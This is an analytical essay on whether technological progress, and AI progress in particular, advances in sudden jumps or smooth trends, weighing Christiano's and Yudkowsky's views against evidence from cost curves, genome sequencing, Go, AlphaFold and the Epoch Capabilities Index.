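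Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised a practical problem with giving secrets much more weight than that. Many startups claim to be about to revolutionise an industry, and their claims often sound plausible and depend on facts about the physical world. Someone who gives a sudden leap in AI more than a 5% chance on those grounds would seem to have to give the startups similar odds. Thiel had been a phenomenally successful investor, but Karnofsky did not think that any of his startups working with physical technology had come close to its grand vision. This was an impression rather than a count, and companies can fail for reasons unrelated to whether their secret was real. Thiel's record is still a useful check on belief in secrets, because he was looking for them deliberately and had the money to pursue them.

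## Do widely funded fields really jump less?

The most direct test of Christiano's claim would follow one metric in each of dozens of fields as funding grew from almost nothing to billions of dollars, and count the jumps at each stage. The fields would include some that received a lot of money but made little progress. Ideally, the money would arrive for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a war. Otherwise we can't tell whether money makes progress smoother or whether investors prefer fields where progress is already smooth.

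No study seems to have compared a field's research spending with how often its performance jumps, because hardly anyone has recorded both for long enough. The aeroplane speed record is perhaps the nearest substitute, and it rose fairly steadily both when aviation was tiny and after it had become a major industry.

### What cost records show

Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared several rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that progress is forecastable and that the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly, typically at 2.5% a year. So if the error starts near zero, doubling the length of a forecast roughly quadruples the logarithmic error. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did nearly as well.

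Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar collection to work out how large such errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random surprise, whose standard deviation is K. They collected 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. For each one, they pretended to be at successive dates in the past and forecast later costs from the five most recent yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years.

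If a forecaster uses m past changes to look τ years ahead, the model's expected error is

mean squared error ÷ K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from surprises that accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate. With five past changes and a ten-year forecast, the right-hand side is 60. A technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year typically has a K of about 0.1, so a ten-year forecast will often be wrong by a factor of two. The cost should fall by a factor of about 2.7 in that time, so progress is predictable in a fairly modest sense.

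A ten-year jump, by contrast, needs a surprise of 10r, where r is the yearly rate of improvement on the logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with K roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76r, so the surprise would be more than ten standard deviations at r = 0.1 and nearly six at r = 0.02. If surprises follow a normal distribution, neither should ever happen in practice. Farmer and Lafond also found little evidence of heavy tails in the forecast errors.

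This is good evidence that unit costs in established industries rarely jump ten years ahead, but much weaker evidence about the largest jumps. The 53 series contain only about a thousand years of data in total, and AI Impacts found an average of about one large robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, the series should contain about one, so finding none would be weak evidence that these industries have fewer large jumps.

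The sample is also far from random. Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability, and about three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. Long series survive mostly for products that succeeded. A product displaced by a new rival within three years leaves a short record, and an invention that never worked leaves none. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. Governments spent heavily on nuclear power, but its cost generally rose by a factor of two or three, so funding doesn't guarantee industry-style progress.

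None of this work compares well-funded fields with poorly funded ones. The closest measure of effort in the data is cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law, which uses cumulative production, only slightly outperforms Moore's law, which uses only the date. The two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

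### Bursts in a crowded industry

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) found that the best electronic components improve in bursts, even though many manufacturers compete to sell similar parts. That competition ought to make components a good example of industry-style progress. They used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, and looked closely at 29 hand-picked capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory. They defined the frontier for each capability as the threshold for the top 1% of a year's products, or the best such threshold so far.

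M'Hamdi and Jeong counted a large enough rise in the frontier as an advance, and a run of consecutive years with advances as an episode. Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted only one year. Across 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

These numbers are less dramatic than they sound, because an advance needs only a gain of about 1.26-fold. If a capability normally improves by 10% a year, that is about two and a half years of progress, well short of AI Impacts' lowest threshold of ten years. It would meet that threshold only in a field that improved by about 2% a year or less.

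We should also expect many one-year episodes if advances arrive at random. In the study's larger sample of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in about 11% of the recorded years. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, about 89% of episodes would last a single year, because the following year would usually bring no advance. The 29 capabilities are a different sample, so the comparison is rough, but a 77.8% share of one-year episodes doesn't suggest unusually sudden progress.

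The 79.3% figure has a similar problem, because every window begins with an advance. Someone who measured rainfall over three-day periods that each started on a wet day would also find that most of the rain fell on the first day.

The larger advances are harder to dismiss. Raising the threshold to about 2.5-fold leaves eighteen episodes, all of which lasted one year. A capability that improves by 10% a year would take nearly ten years to gain that much. Some of these episodes may be artefacts, because a year could qualify with as few as 40 products, in which case one or two unusual listings largely determine the top 1%. But at least a few seem likely to be real, even though this is a commercial industry with plenty of money and competitors.

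M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether the state of the market helps to predict the next advance. Their basic model used only the history of the frontier, and a second model added twenty other indicators, including measures of competition between manufacturers. The second model did worse in 15 of the 19 years they tested. This gives no obvious sign that crowding affects the timing of advances. It doesn't refute Christiano, because the models predicted whether an advance would occur, not how large it would be, and the data contain no prices, sales or research budgets. The smaller steps that Sood and colleagues found in markets with more rival technologies remain better support for his claim.

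### Genome sequencing

Christiano named genome sequencing as one of the technologies he expected AI to resemble, so it is a fair test of his view. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) collected cost reports from the large sequencing centres it funded, and *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the whole series. The estimated cost of sequencing one human-sized genome fell from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, about 35% a year. It then fell much faster, reaching $31,512 in April 2010.

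Applying AI Impacts' formula for exponential trends to these figures gives:

| Period | Fall in cost | Gain on the 2001–2007 trend |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 to January 2008 | 2.3-fold | 1.7 years |
| January to April 2008 | 2.3-fold | 1.7 years |
| April 2008 to April 2010 | 43-fold | 6.8 years |
| Whole period | 227-fold | 10.2 years |

No single quarter comes close to the ten-year threshold. The first twelve months put sequencing only about six years ahead of the old trend, or between eight and nine years if that trend starts in October 2004, when costs were falling more slowly. By this standard, the famous fall in sequencing costs is better described as a change of slope than a jump, because for two years after April 2008 the logarithm of cost fell more than four times as fast as before.

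That technically supports Christiano, but a forecaster who extended the old trend from October 2007 would still have predicted a cost of about $2.5 million in April 2010, nearly eighty times too high. The formula makes this error look small because sequencing was already improving so quickly that ten years of normal progress meant a seventyfold fall in cost. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing also has by far the largest yearly surprises of the 53 technologies, with a K of 0.83, compared with 0.38 for the next noisiest, a type of computer memory.

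Part of the sudden change in 2008 comes from how NHGRI compiled its data. According to NHGRI, all the data up to October 2007 come from the older Sanger method, and all the data from January 2008 come from "second-generation" machines, so a gradual changeover in the laboratories would look sudden in the series. The two methods also differed greatly in cost. *Genome sequencing*, a review of health-economic studies, lists about $500 per million bases (the letters of DNA) for Sanger sequencing and about $60 for the 454, an early second-generation machine.

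A second adjustment works in the opposite direction. The new machines read DNA in shorter pieces, so a laboratory has to read each part of the genome more times to assemble it. NHGRI assumed that Sanger machines needed to cover the genome 6 times, the 454 machines 10 times and the later machines 30 times. Without this fivefold increase, the gain over the two quarters of the changeover would have been about 7.2 years instead of 3.4. The adjustment is reasonable, though it depends on what counts as the same product. For the later figures, NHGRI assumed that scientists already had a reference genome to guide the assembly, which the expensive early work had provided.

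The change of platform therefore affects at most about a third of the ten-year lead. The rest came after April 2008, when the series used the same general type of machine and the same assumption about coverage.

Growth in output explains some of the acceleration. Between 2001 and 2007, the cost per million bases fell by about 40% for each doubling of the centres' recorded cumulative output. That output then doubled about seven times by April 2010, which at the same rate would have cut the cost about 35-fold, but the cost fell more than 1,100-fold. Experience may explain little of even the 35-fold fall, since cheaper sequencing also raised output.

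The fall in cost was also a deliberate goal. NHGRI began awarding grants for new sequencing technology in 2004, when a genome cost about $10 million, and aimed to reach $100,000 in five years. In August 2007, just before the sharp drop, NHGRI (2007) awarded more than $15 million in further grants. The cost in the series fell below $100,000 between July and October 2009. A forecast based on the institute's target would have been far more accurate than one based on the trend. But research programmes often miss their targets, so this isn't a general rule for forecasters.

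The available spending figures don't show that the grants accelerated progress instead of smoothing it, either. NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres peaked at $199 million in 2002 and was about $124 million in 2007. This money mainly paid for sequencing, while companies and separate grants paid for new machines. Because the budget figures exclude the cost of developing technology, they don't show how total investment changed.

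A much less famous fall in 2015 came closer to a jump. Between April and July, the estimated cost fell from $4,211 to $1,363 as the centres started using a new system, the Illumina X Ten. Progress had been slow for several years, so this threefold fall equalled six to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on whether that rate is measured from October 2011 or April 2012. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the chemistry hardly changed and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. Sequencing was by then a mature commercial technology, but one product launch still moved the cost further ahead of its recent trend than any quarter in 2008 had.

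### Small teams and large fields

Studies of scientific papers and patents can compare small groups with large ones across millions of cases. Many use a disruption index. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on, as though it had made that work unnecessary, and low if they cite both.

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied this index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. This fits the image of innovation as the work of a few people, but it is little evidence for or against Christiano's claim, because a crowded field can consist of thousands of small teams.

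In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, its list of most-cited papers changes less and new papers are less likely to disrupt older ones. Christiano could take this as support. But Chu and Evans suggest that researchers in a large field have too much to read and may overlook new ideas. If so, large fields may be leaving good ideas unused, which is nearly the opposite of Christiano's view that the easy gains have gone because so many people have looked for them.

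*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reported a general decline in disruptiveness over several decades, but the number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly stable while total output grew enormously. On that account, additional researchers mostly added smaller contributions, which reduced the large ones' share of the total.

The decline itself is in dispute. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, point out that a paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible disruptiveness score, since the score can't count later citations to references that aren't in the database. Such gaps are more common in older records, so they make old papers look disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that the decline remains when they account for these papers.

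Even if these studies are right, citations don't measure capability. A paper can replace its predecessors in reference lists without making anything faster or cheaper. The X Ten cut the cost of sequencing by two thirds with nearly the same chemistry, and that change would probably hardly show up in a citation index. The studies are reasonable evidence about how scientists build on each other's work, but I would not use them to estimate how often a technology jumps.

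### Effort or technical structure?

Some technologies may improve smoothly because of how they are built, regardless of how much people spend on them. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) try to explain why some technologies improve by 3% a year and others by 65%. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which can then be combined further. The stock of ideas therefore grows exponentially, and science adds new ones so that the combinations don't run out. All technologies draw on this stock, but two technical features determine how much each one benefits.

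The first is how strongly a product's components interact. If changing one part forces engineers to change several others, many good ideas will be hard to use. Basnet and Magee draw on work by Daniel Whitney, who argues that machines designed to carry power can't be divided into independent parts as easily as computer chips can. Engineers designing an engine or a battery spend much of their effort on side effects such as heat and corrosion.

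The second is how performance scales with the design. Suppose performance is proportional to s^A, where s is a design feature that engineers are improving and A is a constant. If s improves at a rate g, performance improves at a rate of A × g. For example, halving the width of a chip's components lets four times as many fit in the same area, so A is effectively 2. An equally clever improvement to another product may bring a much smaller gain.

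If this is right, it complicates the idea that industry-style progress grows predictably with investment. Money might speed up invention in general without doing much for a particular technology whose parts interact badly. It also suggests a reason why progress in well-funded fields might look smooth even if funding doesn't make it smoother. Chip designs allow many small improvements, so chips improve steadily, which attracts investors.

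The model is about long-run rates, though, and does not predict how often technologies jump. Basnet and Magee say it agrees with several known facts and call for independent tests of its other predictions. It is best treated as a plausible rival explanation that any comparison of well-funded and poorly funded fields would have to rule out.

### Where does a field end?

Whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected in response to the 2021 conversations that one can always redraw the boundary afterwards. Her example was startups that succeed where large companies have failed, even though the large companies had every reason to try. A defender of Christiano can say that the field was uncrowded because the startup was the only firm working on its particular problem, but the startup also belonged to the software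 industry, which was very crowded. If a small group built a transformative AI with an unexpected "Technology X", the defender could likewise say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not.

Another commenter replied that we should look at all startups, including the many that fail. If their average returns are ordinary, a few spectacular successes are what we should expect from risky investments. Kosoy didn't think this answered her, because progress can be smooth on average across possible outcomes and still be sudden in the one that occurs. Many people probably tried and failed to build an aeroplane before the Wright brothers, but their failures didn't make the eventual success less abrupt.

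She also suspected that Christiano had cause and effect backwards. Fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract a lot of people because ordinary researchers can make progress there, while fields that offer only a few large improvements attract few. So the number of people working in a field is evidence about the kind of progress it is making now, but a large number is only weak evidence that no large discovery lies ahead.

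In reply, Christiano defined the field by the task instead of the method. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care a lot about, even if the task is as broad as making money. He accepted that this sometimes happens but thought it accounted for a small part of technological progress. He asked for examples of startups that had made rapid, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal.

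This answers much of the complaint, because a boundary drawn around a task can be fixed in advance. If Technology X suddenly became the best way to do an important job, that would count against him however few people had been working on it. There is still some freedom in choosing the task, since "crossing the Atlantic" and "sending a message across the Atlantic" are both reasonable choices with quite different histories.

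Kosoy and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. On reflection, Kosoy thought a new idea usually needs a lot of work before it beats the old technology, so its first useful version may be only slightly better. New ideas would then change the rate of progress more often than they caused a sudden jump, and past trends would be a poor guide to what happens after one arrives. Christiano agreed that new technologies have separate origins, but he expected people in a large field to notice a new technology and invest in it well before it takes the lead. A forecaster could then track fairly smooth progress in both technologies and see the new one catching up.

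Genome sequencing fits both descriptions. The old trend predicted costs poorly after 2007, as Kosoy would expect. But NHGRI had been paying for new methods since 2004, its centres began in 2005 to report which machines they used, and it often collected figures on new machines before they entered production. People with access to those reports could have seen the change coming, though it didn't appear in the official cost series until January 2008.

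## Were the early breakthroughs in AI sudden jumps?

Christiano thought AI sometimes advanced suddenly, but mostly in areas that had received little attention. If he was right, the famous breakthroughs before 2021 should have been larger in neglected fields than in fields where many people had competed for years. Chess, image recognition, Go, protein structure and Atari games allow a rough test, because people kept scores in all five but put very different amounts of work into them.

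### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump was four years' worth in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the same time. Ratings on other lists, where the hardware stayed the same, also rose a lot, so the jump came partly from better software and partly from the new machine.

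The Swedish list only covers programs tested on standard computers, so it may miss an earlier jump. In 1997 Deep Blue, a machine that IBM built for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The best program on the list did not overtake the best human until 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player, but if it was about as good as Kasparov, it was roughly nine years ahead of the programs on the list, presumably in large part because of its hardware.

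### Image recognition

ImageNet was an annual contest in labelling photographs. In 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network created by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, got only 16.4% wrong. Manning's *The AlexNet Moment* explains that the older methods relied on features designed by hand.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years if error rates normally fall in a straight line. But cutting errors from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%, so the paper also measures the jump using the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, and its reciprocal, which gives six. All three figures are below the ten-year threshold.

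However, the contest had run only twice before AlexNet, so the earlier trend is based on a single year's improvement. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011. If it had fallen by only 0.8 percentage points that year, AlexNet would have counted as a jump of more than ten years, even on the straight-line measure. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The data seem too limited to show whether AlexNet was a jump. A similar contest, Pascal VOC, had run since 2005, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* notes, and its longer record might help.

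### Go

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than thirty years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best professionals. Progress was much faster near the end of that period, and Christiano tried to estimate how much faster using Elo ratings.

The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. In the usual version, if one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

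1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) treats a gap of 230 points, which means winning 79% of games, as roughly one amateur rank.

Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. DeepMind's ratings put the program he called AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. (The paper he cited describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017.) So

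3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

and since five years had passed, the program was about 11 years ahead of schedule. He took off at least two years because it ran on more powerful hardware when playing. He also thought that ratings based on a program's games against versions of itself exaggerate the gaps at the top. That suggested seven to nine years, but he later settled on 10 as his best guess. Earlier the same day he had said five or six, so even a well-informed person could easily be out by a factor of two.

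Very large Elo gaps are also hard to check. By the formula, a player 3,200 points ahead would lose about one game in a hundred million. Nobody can measure that directly, so such a gap has to be estimated by adding up smaller gaps between programs closer in strength.

The ten years did not come all at once, either. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give ratings for four versions of AlphaGo. The 2012 system seems to be Crazy Stone, which DeepMind (2017) rated at about 1,900. Applying the jump formula to each step, with Christiano's 200 points a year as the trend, gives:

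| Program | Date | Elo rating | Jump from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2012 | about 1,900 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | about 3 years |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 2.6 years |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4.8 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 0.9 years |

No single version of AlphaGo was five years ahead of the trend. Progress in Go reaches the ten-year threshold only if we count the whole AlphaGo project as one advance. Counting it that way is a judgment call, though it seems reasonable for someone outside DeepMind, who saw a single new team move far ahead of the others within two years.

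Hardware also accounted for much of the first step. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, points out that the largest version of the early AlphaGo used 280 graphics processors, while a version with one would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Other programs had also begun to improve quickly by using neural networks, and DeepMind's comparison left out the newest of these programs.

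Hardware used during play can't explain the later steps, because AlphaGo Zero needed far less of it than the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Schrittwieser's team found that two changes to the design of the neural network each raised the program's rating by about 600 points, or three years of progress at the old rate. One of these changes, the residual network, came from image recognition, a much larger field than computer Go.

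Yudkowsky worried that choosing "stones" as the unit relied on hindsight. He also thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the earlier programs had been strong amateurs except under narrow test conditions. If he was right about those programs, the jump was larger than Christiano estimated.

A forecast made in advance answers the worry about hindsight better than another choice of units does. Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, only one year off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take about another decade. The trend was therefore a better guide than a leading expert to when programs would beat the best humans, but it was a much worse guide to what came next. AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,400 points stronger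 than the version that beat Lee, a gain of seven years' progress in 19 months.

Christiano's explanation was that there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". The team sizes support this. Brundage put DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people, much larger than any earlier Go team that he knew of, while Facebook had one or two people on its program. He concluded that some improvement beyond the small-team trend was predictable once a large company took an interest. However, a forecaster would still have had to know that a large company was about to take an interest.

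### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to predict from the sequence of those molecules. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests how well they do. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers give each team the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and teams typically have three weeks to return predictions. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many atoms are close to their true positions, averaged over four definitions of "close".

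DeepMind first entered the CASP contest in 2018 and won with AlphaFold. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, judged in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that it had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one. At two years per contest, that is 3.6 years of progress in two, or a jump of 1.6 years. He was comparing AlphaFold with the recent average rate of progress. Progress had nearly stalled for about ten years before the 2014 and 2016 contests, and a forecaster who extended that earlier trend would have found a much bigger jump.

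AlphaFold2 was a much greater surprise in 2020. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, it had a median score of 92.4 and usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the next-best predictions scored below 60. One of the assessors, Nick Grishin, said that the team either was close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi wrote that the 2018 result had been faster than usual but within the normal bounds of academic progress, and that the 2020 result was very different.

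The 2020 result is hard to express in years of progress because the proteins change from one contest to the next. The blog post *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) reports that the first AlphaFold raised the score from 40 to about 58, which implies a normal gain of about 10 points per contest. If AlphaFold2 scored between 80 and 90 on comparable proteins, it was roughly two to four years ahead of that trend.

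The score also has a ceiling, which makes the jump look smaller. AlphaFold2's best predictions were about as close to the measured structures as the measurements allowed. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* finds a small improvement from 2020 to 2022 and almost none by 2024, so AlphaFold2 seems to have made most of the gains still possible on this score for single proteins.

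The field was small. In a passage that Hasnain quotes in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated that it had dozens of academic groups and probably researchers in the low hundreds. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2 lists 34 authors. By 2020 the contest had become more competitive. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reports that about half the teams mentioned deep learning in their summaries, and that Microsoft and Tencent had entered. The other teams improved a great deal, but on moderately difficult proteins the best of them typically scored 75, while AlphaFold2 scored about 90.

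AlphaFold is an awkward case for Christiano's claim that valuable fields become crowded. In a passage that appears in Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 "What just happened?"* (2018), AlQuraishi complained that the big drug companies had let a complete outsider beat them at a problem that mattered far more to them than to DeepMind's owner. They had plenty of money and staff, but they concentrated on research aimed at particular drugs. One could explain the jump by saying that the field was uncrowded, but that would mean a field can stay uncrowded for years even when rich companies have an obvious reason to enter it.

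### EfficientZero

EfficientZero, a program that learned to play old Atari video games from about two hours of play per game, came up during the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In November 2021, Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). He considered learning from little data central to progress towards AGI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero, the program that EfficientZero improved on.

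The paper reported scores 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous best. Yudkowsky thought this ratio was a poor measure of the size of the advance, and wanted to know how much more play the earlier program would have needed to match the new scores. Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed about four times as much, although Christiano suspected the true figure was higher.

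Christiano replied that DeepMind had not designed MuZero to learn from so little play, and that the previous record on this test belonged to SPR, a program from a much smaller academic group. SPR was better at predicting what would happen in a game, while MuZero was better at searching through possible moves. EfficientZero combined the two strengths, and he thought an academic would have expected that to work. Beth Barnes, another participant, wondered why DeepMind had not already tried one of EfficientZero's main ideas, which she said people had been discussing since around 2018.

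He also thought that progress had been fast before EfficientZero, perhaps fourfold one year and twofold the next. On those guesses, the amount of play a program needed had been falling about 2.8-fold a year. A fourfold improvement in one year would then be 16 months of progress, or a jump of four months. EfficientZero could not have made the ten-year jump that AI Impacts' threshold requires, because at that rate it would have had to learn in a third of a second what the previous best program learned in eight hours.

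Christiano said a big advance would have surprised him if DeepMind had previously made a similar effort on this test and failed. In that case, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10 to 20% chance of a big advance. He didn't think one unlikely event would refute him, because his claims were about what typically happens.

Yudkowsky answered that if nobody had tried hard for two years, the last step to AGI might also come from a neglected line of research. Christiano expected anything close to transformative AI to have more people working on it than language models had in 2021, and he thought EfficientZero's research area was at least a thousand times more neglected than that. Yudkowsky also argued that if this result was weak evidence because the task had no commercial value, smooth progress on other unprofitable tasks was weak evidence too. That seems fair, and it also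 applies to the chess ratings.

### Did the jumps come where few people worked?

Go and chess fit Christiano's idea well. Far more work had gone into chess programs, and their ratings rose steadily, while only a few tiny teams worked on Go until DeepMind arrived and jumped about ten years ahead. The other cases fit less well. EfficientZero came from the area Christiano ranked as most neglected, but its jump was the smallest when measured in years of progress, because that area was already moving fast. In protein structure prediction, DeepMind's lead grew between 2018 and 2020 even as more companies joined in.

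Five cases are too few to show that less crowded fields have larger jumps. Even if crowding made no difference, the least crowded of the five fields would have the largest jump one time in five. People also remember these cases because they were surprising, and nobody has measured the money and labour in all five on the same basis.

These breakthroughs are also not independent. DeepMind produced the ones in Go and protein structure, as well as the program that EfficientZero improved on. Go and protein structure may be better evidence of what happens when a rich laboratory brings general methods to a small field than of how small fields usually progress. I suspect that a rich laboratory's arrival does make jumps more likely, and that crowding makes them less likely partly because it leaves fewer openings for such a laboratory. But protein structure offered such an opening even though the subject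 was obviously valuable to a very rich industry.

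## Has AI progress become smoother as spending has grown?

In 2021 Christiano thought deep learning was already turning into an industry. In a discussion he and colleagues published, he said that new ideas were increasingly trading off against modest increases in model size, meaning that a laboratory that missed a new idea could make up for it by training a somewhat larger model. AI companies have since spent much more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount of computation used to train notable models grows about fourfold a year. If Christiano was right, progress should have become smoother over the same period.

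### An index of many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor way to check this, because models soon reach the top score and the test stops measuring anything. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a logistic curve to each benchmark, linking a model's general ability to its expected score. The usual formula is

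expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a shows how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. Epoch can use such curves to place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

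These are some of the models that set a new record, from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Company | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
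| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch later put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, at 167. The website Globaia gives a frontier score of 174, but it also puts GPT-4 at 122, so it probably uses a later recalculation of the index and we shouldn't combine the two series.

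The two o1 models were among the first "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Since they appeared, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability.

### How early was o1?

OpenAI released a preview version of o1 on 12 September 2024, and it scores 135.8. The record had risen from 126.2 to 130.0 over the previous 15 months or so, which is 3.0 points a year. Twelve weeks (0.23 years) had passed since the last record, so AI Impacts' formula gives

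(135.8 − 130.0) ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 ≈ 1.7 years

This estimate depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain, with a 90% interval from Epoch of 120.8 to 130.1. If the score was 120.8, the earlier trend was 7.3 points a year and o1-preview was only about seven months early. If it was 130.1, there had been no progress since GPT-4, and the formula gives no result.

GPT-4 also seems to have been unusually good for its time, which would make later progress look slow in a trend that starts with it. o1-preview was 3.2 points above Epoch AI's line through all ten record-setting models without reasoning, or about half a year early. That line was drawn with hindsight, since it includes models released as late as February 2025. But an older Epoch analysis, with data going back to December 2021, found progress of about 8 points a year before April 2024, which also makes o1-preview about half a year early.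 Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but half a year is probably closer to the truth than 1.7 years.

It is also doubtful that this first step was a robust jump. Both o1-preview and o1-mini scored below the top of Epoch's 90% range for the next record on the old trend, which was about 137.7. The full version of o1, three months later, scored 142.7, clearly above the range. If the preview and the full version are treated as one advance, as with AlphaGo, the jump is 3.7 years on the short baseline and 1.3 years on the fitted line.

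None of these figures comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold is nearly impossible to meet in a field moving this fast. At 3 points a year, a ten-year jump in 2024 would have meant going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to roughly Claude Fable 5 in one release. At the current 14 points a year, it would mean gaining 140 points, nearly four times the whole rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5. A forecaster who counts only ten-year jumps will therefore report smooth progress in AI almost whatever happens. Because competitors are usually months apart, one year seems a more sensible threshold, and o1 may have met it.

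### More a change of slope than a jump

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the later data, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

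On the day o1-preview came out, the index's fitted reasoning line was 4.7 points above the older line. By June 2026 the gap would have been about 18 points if the older line had continued, so the initial jump accounts for roughly a quarter of the difference and the steeper slope for the rest. At the old rate, the frontier would have needed nearly three more years to reach its June 2026 level. AI's largest departure from its trend came mainly from a lasting change of slope, as it did for genome sequencing after 2007.

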